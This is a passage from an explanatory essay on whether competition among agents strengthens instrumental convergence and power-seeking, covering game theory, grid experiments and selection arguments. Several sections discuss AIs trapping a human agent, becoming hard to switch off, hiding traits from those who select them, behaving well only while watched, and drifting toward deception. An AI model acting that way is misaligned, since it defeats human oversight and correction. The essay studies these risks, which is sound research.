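and the two sides are equal only at a Nash equilibrium. The proof is short. Each player's POWER is at least as large as the reward its current strategy earns, and those rewards add up to *c*. The total exceeds *c* only if some player could do better than it is doing.

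In one game, two players each show one side of a coin. The first player wins 1 point if the sides match, and the second wins 1 point if they differ, so their rewards always add up to 1.

| How both players choose | First player's POWER | Second player's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Heads 70% of the time | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Heads 50% of the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

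In the first row, the first player wins every time, but the second could also win every time by switching to tails. The second player's mistake therefore counts as power for both of them. As players improve, such mistakes disappear and total POWER falls to *c*. After that, one player can gain POWER only if another loses some. Stavrianos and Turner conclude that power becomes scarcer as agents grow more capable.

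A commenter objected that this is fairly obvious, since playing a constant-sum game better means leaving the others less room to get what they want. Turner replied that he had first expected POWER to add up to a constant under any strategies, which the theorem shows to be false. The result is more informative than the commenter suggested, but it assumes that the agents' goals are exactly opposed. Two agents with randomly chosen goals aren't normally in that situation, since an outcome may be good for both or bad for both. The theorem also doesn't show how often agents become rivals.

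At the other extreme, all players have identical rewards, and Stavrianos and Turner suspect that each then has the maximum possible POWER. A follow-up, *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility* (2021), treats the two extremes as limiting cases of a general relationship between how well agents' goals agree and how scarce power is. But identical goals don't guarantee maximum POWER if the players fail to coordinate. Suppose two friends get 1 point each for meeting at a good café, half a point each for meeting at a bad one, and nothing for missing each other. If both plan to go to the bad café, neither can do better by changing plans alone, so each has a POWER of one half.

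Turner later added a note warning that the post treats reward functions as specifying an agent's goals. He considers this a misconception about trained systems, because rewards change how a system behaves during training without necessarily becoming its goals. This doesn't affect the proof, but it limits what the proof can show about trained systems.

### Unrelated goals on a shared grid

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, the last of a series of three posts, examine agents whose goals are neither opposed nor shared. Two agents move around a grid. H stands for a human and A for a powerful AI. The procedure has four steps:

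1. Draw a reward function for each agent at random. Every arrangement of the two agents on the grid gets one number between 0 and 1 for H and another, unrelated number for A.
2. Find H's best policy, assuming that A moves at random.
3. Freeze H's policy and find A's best policy against it.
4. Repeat this for many pairs of reward functions, and average how well each agent does from each arrangement. These averages are the agents' POWERs.

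The steps are in this order because of an assumption that AI would learn so much faster than people that people would seem static. H has no chance to adapt to the A it ends up facing.

Harris and Suo then compare the two agents' POWERs across all arrangements. A correlation of 1 means that the same arrangements are best for both agents, and a negative correlation means that arrangements that are good for one tend to be bad for the other. On a 3-by-3 grid, which allows 81 arrangements, the correlation was about −0.5, even though the agents could pass through each other. H had the most POWER when it was in the center with A in a corner. A also had the most POWER in the center, but H's position hardly affected A's POWER.

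When both agents had the same reward function, the correlation was 1. H then had slightly more POWER when A was in the center and H was in a corner (0.921) than when their positions were reversed (0.914), presumably because A was better at pursuing their common goal. The researchers also tested mixtures in which the agents shared a reward function in some draws and had unrelated ones in the rest. The correlation rose to zero when they shared one in about a fifth of the draws.

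Their larger environment was a maze with 31 open cells. They varied the discount rate and whether the agents could occupy the same cell:

| Discount rate | Agents can share a cell | Agents block each other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (short-sighted) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 (far-sighted) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Blocking made short-sighted agents less opposed to each other, since they get in each other's way when adjacent and both benefit from keeping apart. But it made far-sighted agents more opposed, because one corridor in the maze is a dead end, and A has the most POWER when H is inside it and A is close enough to trap it there. Signs of this tactic appeared abruptly once the discount rate rose above about 0.9. Below that, the benefits of trapping H came too late to matter much to A.

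In the maze with two agents, a longer planning horizon weakened the opposition between them when they could share a cell, and made no difference to the correlation when they couldn't. This is surprising given the series' experiments with a single agent. In those, a short-sighted agent had high POWER at junctions all over the maze, while a far-sighted one had it in a few central cells. Harris and Suo thought this hinted that far-sighted agents might compete for those cells.

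The effect of grid size is harder to determine. The maze has corridors and dead ends that the small grid lacks, so differences between the two could come from size, shape or both. Harris and Suo describe their results as a few examples from hundreds of experiments and don't claim to have surveyed environments systematically.

### How much conflict the grid builds in

The objection that conflict is present from the start applies to the grid in a weaker form. The agents' rewards don't add up to a constant, so both can do well at once. But each agent's rewards depend on where both agents are, so when A moves one cell, the rewards for all the cells around H change. In effect, both agents are trying to control the same pair of positions.

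Suppose each agent cared only about its own position, and the agents could pass through each other. H's POWER would then depend only on where H is, and A's only on where A is. The correlation between the two across all the arrangements would be exactly zero, although the agents' goals would be just as unrelated as before. Unrelated goals are therefore not enough to produce rivalry, which arises in this model because each agent has preferences about what the other one does.

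That is realistic for two companies that want to build on the same land, but not for two hobbyists working in separate garages. Agents probably get in each other's way more often as an environment becomes more crowded, which is a reason to expect rivalry to grow with the number of agents. But this argument applies only where agents share space and resources, not where new agents bring their own.

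Freezing H's policy also favors conflict. If H could learn about A, it would presumably stay out of the dead end, and A would lose its best opportunity. The agents also can't communicate or make agreements.

The correlation doesn't measure how much H stands to gain or lose. In one pair of arrangements in the maze, with short-sighted agents that can share a cell, H's POWER is 0.680 when A is in a corridor and 0.653 when A is at a junction with more options. Keeping A in the corridor is worth about 0.03 to H, on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1. On average, H wouldn't give up much to restrict A in that way. The series also averages over goals and doesn't count how many of them would lead H to restrict A.

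### Threat: attacking out of fear

Agents can end up fighting even if neither would gain from the other's loss. Leibo and colleagues distinguish greed, where an agent gains by exploiting a partner who cooperates, from fear, where it stops cooperating so that a partner can't exploit it. In a Stag Hunt, fear is the only reason not to cooperate. In their version, the two players get 4 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3.

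Both players like mutual cooperation best. But suppose one of them thinks the other will cooperate with probability *q*. Cooperating is worth 4*q* to that player, and not cooperating is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*), so cooperation pays only if

*q* > 1/2

A player who is 60% confident in the other player cooperates, while one who is 40% confident doesn't, even though their final goals are the same.

BA's attack on the erratic overseers in Armstrong's grid is of this kind, since BA and the overseers want the same thing. A reader of Harris and Suo's series suggested that something similar could happen between two agents that want to build exactly the same house but know little about how the other thinks. Each might protect itself to make sure the house gets built properly, collect materials for its defenses, and eventually fight the other over them. Their grid model can't test this, because A learns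 its policy with full knowledge of H's, and H never considers that there might be an optimized A.

The number of agents matters most when some of them may be dangerous. If each of an agent's neighbors has an independent 5% chance of being dangerous, the chance that at least one is dangerous is 5% with one neighbor, 40% with ten and 92% with fifty. Almost any agent that has to survive to reach its goal then has a reason to invest in defense, whatever that goal is. But more neighbors also mean more possible allies, and an agent with fifty neighbors may be safer joining a defensive pact than attacking anyone.

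### A world of many powers

Tarsney gives a reason to think competition makes convergence *less* useful for prediction. Near-absolute power is attractive to agents with almost any goal, since they don't have to give up one kind of power to get another.

In a world with many powerful agents, like the human world today, even the strongest can't hope for anything like this. Seeking power usually means taking serious risks and giving up other things an agent might want, such as a quiet, carefree private life, to use Tarsney's example. Agents will weigh these drawbacks differently depending on their goals, so without knowing those goals, we can't predict much about what they will do.

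This claim is about what we can predict, and it is compatible with many agents seeking some power. It also assumes that agents who opt out are left alone. A quiet private life is much more attractive in a country with courts and police than in a war zone.

### Deterrence, trade and trust

Adding rivals can make an environment more peaceful by making aggression less worthwhile. Suppose an agent can try to seize resources worth 10 from a neighbor. It has a 70% chance of succeeding and loses 20 if it fails, so on average it gains 1. Now add other agents who have a 50% chance of punishing any attack, successful or not, by taking 5 from the attacker. The attacker now loses 1.5 on average, so it does better not to attack.

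Nearly all agents that rely on deterrence still have a reason to acquire and maintain some power, because they need enough strength to retaliate. More agents may therefore seek power (greater breadth) while seeking less of it (smaller extent), with almost all of them armed but hardly any trying to conquer the others.

An agent can also gain power over a rival by having *fewer* options, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of power as a range of possibilities. Another reader of the series gave the example of a used-car sale in which buyer and seller would both accept any price between $5,000 and $10,000. If the buyer makes a binding public promise to pay no more than $5,000, the seller's best response is to sell at that price. The buyer gets the lowest price in the range by giving up the option to pay more. An agent that sought only to keep its options open would not make such a promise,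 and so would bargain badly.

Trade gives agents a reason to keep others capable. The paperclip maker has no use for a processor that is especially good at arithmetic, and the machine computing pi has no use for steel wire. If each holds what the other needs, trading is likely to use fewer resources than fighting. In this respect, agents with different goals make better partners than agents with similar goals, because they compete for fewer of the same things. The argument is weaker for energy, which both machines want.

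An agent that hopes to go on trading also needs others to trust it. Leibo and colleagues give payoffs for a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation earns 3 points each, exploiting a cooperator earns 4, and mutual refusal earns 1 each. Suppose two agents play this game repeatedly, and each will refuse to cooperate forever once the other has cheated. Cooperating throughout is worth 3/(1 − γ), while cheating now is worth 4 + γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount rate. Cooperation is at least as good as long as

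γ ≥ 1/3

Farsighted agents therefore have reason to keep their promises, whether they want paperclips or digits of pi. A reputation for reliability is useful for a wide range of final goals, so it meets Bostrom's definition of a convergent instrumental goal, just as money does. Competition can make agents with different goals behave more alike by making them all more cooperative.

Morris (2025), in *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)*, argues more sweepingly that advanced intelligences would favor negotiation and mutual benefit. Morris also argues that people expect machines to compete in zero-sum ways because humans evolved competing for food. The paper presents a conceptual framework and proposes an experiment, but reports no results. Its optimistic conclusion also depends on the other party remaining worth negotiating with.

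That condition is the weak point of any argument from trust. Suppose cheating once let an agent take over its partner's resources for good, so it earned 4 points in every later round instead of 1. Cheating would then be worth 4/(1 − γ), which is more than the 3/(1 − γ) from cooperating at every discount rate. A farsighted agent would have no more reason to cooperate than a shortsighted one, because nobody would be left to punish it.

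### What decides between the two cases

The earlier formula for risky gambles can combine these considerations. If the bad outcome is worth 0, the highest risk an agent will accept is the value it would gain from more power divided by the value of its position with that power. The table applies this formula to four invented situations.

| Situation | Value without more power | Value with more power | Highest acceptable risk |
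|---|---|---|---|
| Near-absolute power is within reach | 0.30 | 0.95 | 68% |
| Many powers, and weaker agents are safe | 0.30 | 0.40 | 25% |
| The same, but power costs the agent its quiet life | 0.30 | 0.35 | 14% |
| Many powers, and stronger agents rob weaker ones | 0.10 | 0.40 | 75% |

Tarsney's argument concerns the difference between the first row and the middle two. Rivals limit what an agent can win, so it will accept less risk to win it. The argument leaves out the case in the last row, where rivals also make life worse for agents without power. An agent may then take greater risks for a modest gain than it would for near-absolute power in a safe world.

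An additional rival can therefore raise or lower how much an agent will sacrifice for power, depending on whether the rival does more to increase the danger of lacking power or to reduce the value of having it. If agents can defend themselves easily, identify who attacked them and rely on others to punish the attacker, new rivals mostly reduce what there is to win. If a surprise attack can settle matters permanently, new rivals mostly add danger, and whoever strikes first may also gain nearly absolute power. The stability of a world with many powers then depends on how well its weakest members can survive a first strike.

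## Selection: which agents survive competition

Agents may arm themselves against rivals because they see a reason to, but competition can also make a population uniform without any member reasoning about competition. Agents that neglect survival or resources disappear, and copies of the others replace them. Unlike instrumental convergence, this process of selection can change which final goals are present in the population.

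Suppose a population contains ten kinds of agent in equal numbers, each with a different final goal, and only one kind gathers resources. In each round, 95% of the gatherers and 85% of the others survive, and copies of the survivors fill the empty places. The gatherers' share rises from 10% to 51% after 20 rounds and 97% after 50. An observer would then see near-total agreement on gathering, but only because agents with the other nine goals had almost vanished. No agent changed its behavior, and breadth, the share of goals that lead an agent to gather, is still one in ten.

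Selection can also remove agents that acted rationally. An agent that wants a bridge finished before a flood might burn all its fuel on the work. That is the best policy for its goal, but it leaves no successors, while an agent that hoards fuel out of habit survives. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) treats selection as a proven source of selfish and aggressive creatures, but instrumental convergence as a conjecture that depends on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are linked.

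### Agents that never know the rules

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) applied selection to agents that had no chance to reason about it. Each population had 20 agents, all using the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before any question. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered the same arithmetic problem. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. One market fined them 500 for each wrong answer, while the other charged 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote.

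When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one whose prompt was rewritten from that of one of the five most profitable agents. Nobody told the agents about the payments, and they had no memory of earlier rounds. In a third condition, there were no payments, and two randomly chosen agents left each round. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Founders with descendants at the end, out of 20 |
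|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 | 5.1 |
| Charge per token | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 | 1.3 |
| Random removal | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 | 6.7 |

The changes under random removal could be due to chance, though rewriting a prompt may itself tend to make answers longer and better. The two markets pushed the same model in opposite directions, so competition itself favored neither accuracy nor brevity. The second market greatly reduced accuracy even though it put no price on it, because agents that write out their working make fewer mistakes but use more tokens. Charging for tokens therefore removed the accurate agents, and one of the surviving prompts began "You are a silent calculator".

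The payment rules probably help explain why one market kept more family lines than the other. In the market with fines, an agent breaks even at 80% accuracy, and by the end the average agent was earning about 70 units a round, so it was at little risk of bankruptcy. In the market that charges for tokens, an agent breaks even at 100 tokens, and the average agent was still writing 160 in the last round. Bankruptcies continued there, and in eight of the ten runs every final agent descended from a single founder.

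Neither trait is on Bostrom's list of convergent goals. The experiment shows that selection can produce traits that agents might otherwise adopt through reasoning, but it doesn't show that selection favors survival-seeking or the pursuit of resources beyond what the payment rule requires.

### Changing goals to stay alive

Agents clever enough to foresee selection might change their own goals before it removes them. Bostrom expected agents to protect their final goals, but Omohundro had noted an exception: an agent might give itself a taste for revenge to deter attackers. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, develop this exception for artificial general intelligence (AGI). They expect an agent to rewrite its utility function mainly when three conditions hold:

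- It expects to do better by the standards of its current utility function.
- It cares how other agents will treat it.
- Other agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

In one example, an agent promises Alice a reward if she treats it well. She doesn't believe the promise, because once she has treated the agent well, it would only lose by rewarding her. If she sees the agent rewrite its goals so that it hates breaking its word, she will believe it, and the agent ends up better off as judged by its original goals.

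How much an agent rewrites depends on its environment. An agent far more powerful than all others has no reason to change, while one that faces a few powerful agents will change somewhat. In what Miller and colleagues call a hyper-competitive environment, it will give up almost everything it originally valued. Such an environment has four features:

1. Many AGIs compete for limited resources that they need to survive.
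2. Being slightly less competitive than its neighbors kills an AGI.
3. All of them have the same technology.
4. They don't coordinate to reduce competition.

In one model, an agent's utility function gives weight *p* to influencing other agents and 1 − *p* to everything else. Agents meet in random pairs each day and can reliably cooperate only if their utility functions show that they intend to, so a higher *p* brings in more resources. If every agent starts with a *p* of 0.50 and the poorest 30% are about to die, an agent that moves to 0.51 is safe. The others follow, so an agent then needs 0.52 to be safe, and the climb continues until *p* is close to 1. Even a paperclip maker has reason to join in, because it will probably make more paperclips if it survives caring 1% about them than if it dies. If a single utility function is best for acquiring resources, every survivor ends up with it.

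The argument depends mainly on the second feature. If any agent with a *p* of at least 0.40 got enough to live on, whatever its neighbors had, *p* would stop rising at 0.40 and agents could keep 60% of their original goals. Scarcity produces a single utility function only if survival depends on outdoing others.

Miller and colleagues give several reasons why agents might still not become identical. The best utility function near a black hole may differ from the best one between galaxies, although one master function could specify what to value in each place. Agents might also agree on a maximum *p*, though each could secretly break the agreement to gain an advantage over a neighbor. And a careful paperclip maker would change itself only in ways it expects to produce more paperclips, so it would probably never lose all interest in them.

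They also describe a case in which the best utility function depends on which ones the other agents have. Suppose Aggressive and Passive agents meet at random and dispute a prize worth 4. Two Passive agents share it, and an Aggressive agent takes all of it from a Passive one. If two Aggressive agents fight and each ends up with −1, the two types do equally well when two-thirds of the population is Aggressive. If each ends up with −6, that share falls to one-quarter. Aggressive agents take over completely only if both fighters still come out ahead. In this example, therefore, more damaging fights keep both types in the population.

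### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems will evolve whether or not they can rewrite their goals. He reasons that natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development and tends to produce selfish behavior, so the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

Hendrycks supports the first premise with the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. The first is *variation*, which AI agents will have because people adapt them to different tasks. The second is *retention*, where later versions resemble earlier ones, as they do when developers build on existing systems. The third is *differential fitness*, where some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks adds that competition has already eroded safety. The chess program Deep Blue followed rules that people could inspect, whereas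 later systems taught themselves in ways that their makers don't fully understand.

For the second premise, he compares an agent that will never break the law with one that merely avoids getting caught. The second has more options, so it will generally do better. An AI that its operator can easily switch off is also less likely to persist than one built into daily operations. And an agent with more influence and resources is better at achieving its creator's goals, which encourages people to adopt it. In this last case, instrumental convergence contributes to selection, since people copy the agent because its resources made it effective.

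In this argument, "selfish" describes behavior that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. An AI that automates a job and leaves someone unemployed often counts. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) also counts an AI that helps people build more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to interpret. This broad definition makes the conclusion easier to establish, but an AI can meet it without resisting shutdown or wanting anything.

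Hendrycks also appeals to the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*)/w̄ + E(*w*Δ*z*)/w̄

Here *z* is the value of an agent's trait, *w* is the number of copies the agent leaves, Δ*z* is the difference in the trait between its copies and itself, and bars mark averages. The first term is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term accounts for imperfect copying.

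Suppose half of all AIs are hard to switch off, and each AI that is easy to switch off leaves one copy. If each hard-to-switch-off AI leaves 1.5 copies, and the copies all inherit the trait, the share that is hard to switch off rises from 50% to 60%. If a fifth of those copies turn out easy to switch off, the share is 48% instead. If all copies inherit the trait but operators dislike it and make only 0.5 copies of each AI that has it, the share falls to 33%. Lewontin's conditions hold in all three cases, so selection is at work in each, but its direction depends on who decides what to copy.

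### Breeding and running wild

Boudry and Friederich make the main published objection in *The Selfish Machine?*. They argue that Hendrycks shows AI development meets Lewontin's minimal conditions for natural selection, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses what survives. Dog breeding meets the same conditions, yet breeders have produced meek, obedient dogs by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich consider AI systems domesticated too, because people decide which ones to build, release and withdraw. Domesticated doesn't mean safe, since people also breed fighting dogs and an army might want lethal machines.

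Boudry and Friederich reply to the point about competition with examples from other industries. Aviation became safer while airlines competed, because passengers wanted safe flights, regulators set standards and accidents were expensive. After the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. They concede that AI has a much wider range of uses than aircraft or nuclear reactors, and that its workings are harder to understand.

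Their treatment of deception is less convincing. An AI that understands how people select it might hide traits they would remove. Boudry and Friederich answer that such an AI would already have to be selfish, which threatens to make the argument circular. But a paperclip-making AI could hide its goal just because it expects fewer paperclips if someone changes it. Instrumental reasoning can thus lead to concealment, and selection can then spread it. Boudry and Friederich don't consider this combination because they leave instrumental convergence outside the scope of their paper.

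Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's *Evolvable AI* separates "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment. Their later *Reply to Boudry* (2026) argues that even breeding can go wrong, because people will be able to judge complex systems only by their outward behavior and may miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry answered in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also judged by outward traits for millennia without understanding genetics. This is a fair reply about ordinary traits, but a dog can't work out what its breeder wants and behave well only while watched, as an AI might.

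### Competitors that grow apart

Biology also offers evidence that competition makes competitors different. Darwin argued that when organisms compete for limited resources, selection favors those least like their competitors. The result, which biologists call character displacement, is that species living in the same place evolve different forms and so compete less with each other.

Measurements of two chaffinch species on Tenerife fit this pattern. *Disentangling Ancient Interactions* reports that the biologist Grant found no overlap between their bill measurements. The bills' widths are 42% and 44% of their lengths, so the birds differ mainly in size. Bill size helps determine which seeds a finch can crack. *Urbanization erodes niche segregation in Darwin's finches* reports that small, medium and large ground finches on the Galápagos likewise eat small, medium and large seeds, respectively,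 but that city life weakens this separation.

A difference between two species doesn't by itself prove that competition caused it. Biologists usually compare places where the species live together with places where each lives alone, and sometimes they find that competition wasn't the cause. *Environmental determinism, and not interspecific competition, drives morphological variability in Australasian warblers* reports one such finding. Niches can also overlap and change. *Every inch a finch* notes that on the island of Daphne Major, finches with different beaks have broadly overlapping diets that shift with the seed crop.

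These finches are evidence against the idea that competition always leads to a single type. They are much weaker evidence against convergence on survival and resources, since the species diverged in which seeds they eat, but every finch still has to eat and avoid being eaten. Similarly, a coding assistant and a companion chatbot could end up with little in common except a need for users and computing power. Hendrycks himself expects AI agents to specialize.

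### One type or many

How many types of agent survive depends mostly on the number of separate resources. Suppose 90 agents can do only legal work and 10 can do only medical work, and each field pays a total of 100 a day. The legal agents earn about 1.1 each and the medical agents earn 10, so people will copy the medical agents until the two groups are equal in size. If there is only legal work, the medical agents disappear. An environment that is richer because it has more separate resources therefore supports more types, even when competition for each resource is intense.

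A change in resources can also push a whole population in one direction for a time. *Fluctuating selection* describes a drought on Daphne Major in 1976–77 that favored plants with large, tough seeds, which only finches with powerful beaks could eat. The medium ground finch's beak depth increased at a rate equivalent to about 5% in two years. After heavy rain in 1983 brought back smaller seeds, selection reversed the change within a few years.

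Where agents depend on one resource, the favored type takes over faster when selection is stronger. If two types start out equally common and one leaves 10% more copies per round, it makes up 99% of the population after about 48 rounds. With a 1% advantage, that takes about 460 rounds, and the environment may change before then. Chance alone also eliminates some family lines. When agents were removed at random in the experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, only about 7 of 20 founders still had descendants after 25 rounds.

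Copying errors and deliberate redesign keep introducing new types of agent. Companies also borrow ideas from one another, which Boudry and Friederich think weakens natural selection by mixing lineages. This borrowing may still make products more alike, because a technique that works for one company can spread to all of them without any company failing.

### What people select for

Some developers already use selection on purpose. In *DarwinX (2026)*, researchers at Salesforce leave the language model unchanged and keep the versions of its harness (the prompts, tools, memory and control flow around it) that perform best on measured tasks. This is breeding, since people choose the measure, but the collapse in accuracy among the silent calculators shows that traits nobody measures can still go badly wrong.

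If developers copy whatever earns money and customers can't check what they buy, a deployed model's future can depend on how well it deceives people. Boudry's claim that it never does is too strong in that case. In *Evolving Deception (2026)*, language-model agents that competed and rewrote their own strategies drifted toward deception, even where honest strategies could have worked. The study covered 50 scenarios and six agents. The agents learned and were not replaced, so the result concerns which strategies succeed under competition more than it concerns selection. Developers who tune language models to win over audiences create a similar pressure through training.

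Whether people select against a behavior depends on how often they catch it. The AIs in the earlier example, which are hard to switch off, leave 1.5 copies each. If inspectors remove a fraction *d* of them before anyone copies them, these AIs leave 1.5 × (1 − *d*) copies on average, so their share falls only if *d* is above one-third. Inspectors will catch an AI that openly refuses to shut down nearly every time, but they may never see a problem with one that has merely become inconvenient to replace.

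Customers probably want mild forms of some behaviors on Bostrom's list. A coding agent that restarts after a crash and asks for more computing time when it needs it is a better product than one that gives up. An agent that locks out its owner is a much worse product. Such markets would increase the number of agents that seek resources but limit how far they go, at least where customers can see what the agents are doing.

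That limit depends on people controlling which agents get copied. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems might seek dominance and resist being switched off if they copied themselves and competed without supervision for many generations. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Rana and Singh (2026) point out in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators would first need a measurable way to tell when a deployed system has become able to evolve.

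## Higher rewards to success

Armstrong's claim also says that convergence grows stronger as the rewards for success grow, though he never varied the rewards in his grid. The simplest way to vary them is to multiply every payoff by the same number, and for an agent that maximizes expected utility this changes nothing. If λ is a positive number and *c* is any constant,

argmax E[λU + *c* | π] = argmax E[U | π]

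Multiplying every reward by the same positive number widens the gaps between policies without reordering them, so the best policy stays the best. An agent that maximizes expected reward will choose a 50% chance of 10 over a sure 4. It will make the same choice when the amounts are 10,000 and 4,000, because the potential gain and the amount at risk have grown by the same factor. Higher rewards can therefore change what such an agent does only if they are higher relative to something else, such as a penalty, a fallback option or a delay.

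This result holds only for agents that maximize expected utility, and Thorstad notes that many arguments for power-seeking assume agents of roughly this kind. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial language models that don't fit the assumption well. Each model played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, with instructions to minimize its penalties. The researchers repeated the game with all the penalties multiplied by each of ten numbers, from 0.01 to 1,000. Grok 4.20 cooperated in 27% of its decisions at one scale and 91% at another, while Claude Haiku 4.5's rate stayed between 37% and 45%. Some models cooperated more as the penalties grew, and Qwen3 cooperated slightly less.

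The largest shifts came at the low end, where the penalties were mostly fractions, so the models may have been responding to how the numbers looked rather than to the stakes. In any case, the models didn't respond in a common direction, which Armstrong's claim would require.

### A tool worth a risk

Suppose an agent can try for a prize worth *V* directly, with a 50% chance of success, or seize a tool first. Seizing the tool carries a 10% risk that the agent is destroyed and gets nothing, but if it survives, its chance of success is 90%. Its overall chance with the tool is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The expected value is therefore 0.81*V* with the tool and 0.5*V* without it, so the agent seizes the tool whatever the prize is worth.

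Now add a fixed cost of 3, in the same units as *V*, which the agent pays whether or not it survives. It seizes the tool only if 0.81*V* − 3 is more than 0.5*V*, which means

*V* > 3/0.31 ≈ 9.7

The last column of the table gives the highest risk of destruction at which the tool is still worth seizing, with the fixed cost unchanged.

| Prize | Expected value of trying directly | Expected value of seizing the tool | Highest acceptable risk |
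|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.05 | None |
| 10 | 5 | 5.1 | 11% |
| 20 | 10 | 13.2 | 28% |
| 100 | 50 | 78 | 41% |

A bigger prize makes the agent accept more risk, but never more than about 44%. This is because the agent already has an even chance of winning the prize without the tool, and that chance also becomes more valuable as the prize grows.

To see the effect on breadth, take ten agents with different final goals, whose prizes are worth 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20. Six of them seize the tool. If every prize doubles, eight do, and if every prize grows tenfold, all ten do. But if the cost doubles along with the prizes, the number stays at six. (Each agent's prize has to be measured against that agent's own cost, since there is no common unit in which to compare the utilities of agents with different goals.)

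Higher prizes therefore increase breadth only when costs rise less than proportionally. Often costs rise just as much, because people guard valuable things more carefully. If seizing the tool always cost 40% of the prize, no agent would seize it, however large the prize, because the tool adds only 31% of the prize.

Higher rewards can also make the agent more cautious, depending on which outcomes they are for. Suppose there is no fixed cost and *V* is 10, but the agent also receives a bonus for surviving, whether or not it wins the prize. Seizing the tool adds 3.1 to its expected prize but loses it, on average, a tenth of the bonus. Once the bonus is above 31, the agent leaves the tool alone because it has too much to lose.

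### Goals that can be satisfied

Larger rewards increase breadth only among goals that benefit from more reward. A robot that wants exactly one box in the square gains nothing from an environment that offers a hundred. Suppose three robots value *n* boxes at *n*, √*n* and 1 respectively, and seizing the tool reduces each robot's utility by 3. With one box on offer, none of them seizes the tool. With a hundred, the first robot values the boxes at 100 and the second at 10, so both seize it. The third still values them at 1 and would not seize the tool however many boxes were on offer.

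The usual reply is that an agent with a modest goal can still seek certainty, as Bostrom's agent does when it keeps checking its 32 paperclips. The tool example supports this reply when success is in doubt. If there is no fixed cost, a robot that wants only one box will accept a 10% risk of destruction to raise its chance of delivering the box from 50% to 81%, just as readily as a robot that wants more boxes.

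But the reply is much weaker when the agent is already likely to succeed. Suppose the robot has a 99% chance of success without the tool and 99.9% with it. It will now accept at most about a 0.9% risk of destruction to get the tool. If seizing the tool carries no risk but reduces the robot's reward by 3, the robot will seize it only if the one box is worth more than 333. BA, the robot in Armstrong's grid that wants a single box, is in much the same position when the overseers are reliable. It has a reason to attack them only if attacking has almost no downside.

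For goals like these, higher stakes mean that failure is worse relative to what it takes to prevent it. Satisfiable agents may also want different means from more ambitious agents, as Tarsney's easily pleased agents do when they choose blocking over boosting. Higher stakes could lead satisfiable agents to converge on guarding against failure while more ambitious agents converge on expansion.

### Longer horizons and weaker discounting

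An agent can also have more to gain because it cares about more of the future. An agent with a discount rate γ of 0 cares only about its next reward. Turner and colleagues point out that, for such an agent at the fork with three ways out, the left and right rooms are equally likely to be the better choice if rewards are independent and identically distributed. By the same reasoning, shutdown is as likely to be best as either room, so each way out is best for a third of goals. If rewards are uniformly distributed, raising γ close to 1 increases the share of goals that favor avoiding shutdown from about 67% to about 76%, even though the environment and its rewards stay the same.

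Patience matters even more when a means takes time to acquire. Suppose there is no fixed cost, but seizing the tool delays the prize by ten steps. The agent now compares 0.5*V* with 0.81γ¹⁰*V*, and prefers the tool only if

γ > 0.953

An agent with a discount factor γ of 0.9 won't wait for the tool even if the prize is a reward of a billion. The value the agent loses by waiting grows in proportion to the prize, so a bigger prize doesn't make it more willing to wait.

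When success brings a steady income instead of a single prize, a longer horizon makes success worth more, as a bigger prize would. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step, and a tool available immediately would raise this to 2. The extra income is worth 1/(1 − γ) in total, which is 10 if γ is 0.9 and 100 if γ is 0.99, so the more patient agent will give up ten times as much reward to get the tool. But a longer horizon doesn't necessarily make an agent accept more risk. If getting the tool instead carries a one-time risk of destruction, both agents will accept a risk of up to 50%, because the patient agent also has ten times as much to lose.

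A patient agent has more reason to build its own tools and to keep its promises to partners it expects to trade with for a long time, so patience doesn't especially favor seizing things, either.

### Prizes that others want

When several agents want the same prize, the value of fighting for it depends on how many others fight. Biologists study this with the hawk-dove game, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) traces to a 1973 paper by John Maynard Smith and George Price. Two animals contest a resource worth *V*. As with the Aggressive and Passive agents above, a hawk takes everything from a dove, and two doves share. When two hawks fight, each is equally likely to win *V* or to lose *C* through injury.

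If a share *h* of the population are hawks, the expected payoffs are:

- for a hawk, *h*(*V* − *C*)/2 + (1 − *h*)*V*
- for a dove, (1 − *h*)*V*/2

As long as *V* is less than *C*, these are equal when

*h* = *V*/*C*

The population settles at this share. If there are fewer hawks, they do better than doves and become more common. If there are more, they injure one another too often and decline. Memorial University's *Evolutionary Game Theory* works through the case of *V* = 2 and *C* = 10, where 20% are hawks. If *V* is at least *C*, everyone is a hawk. The table keeps *C* at 10.

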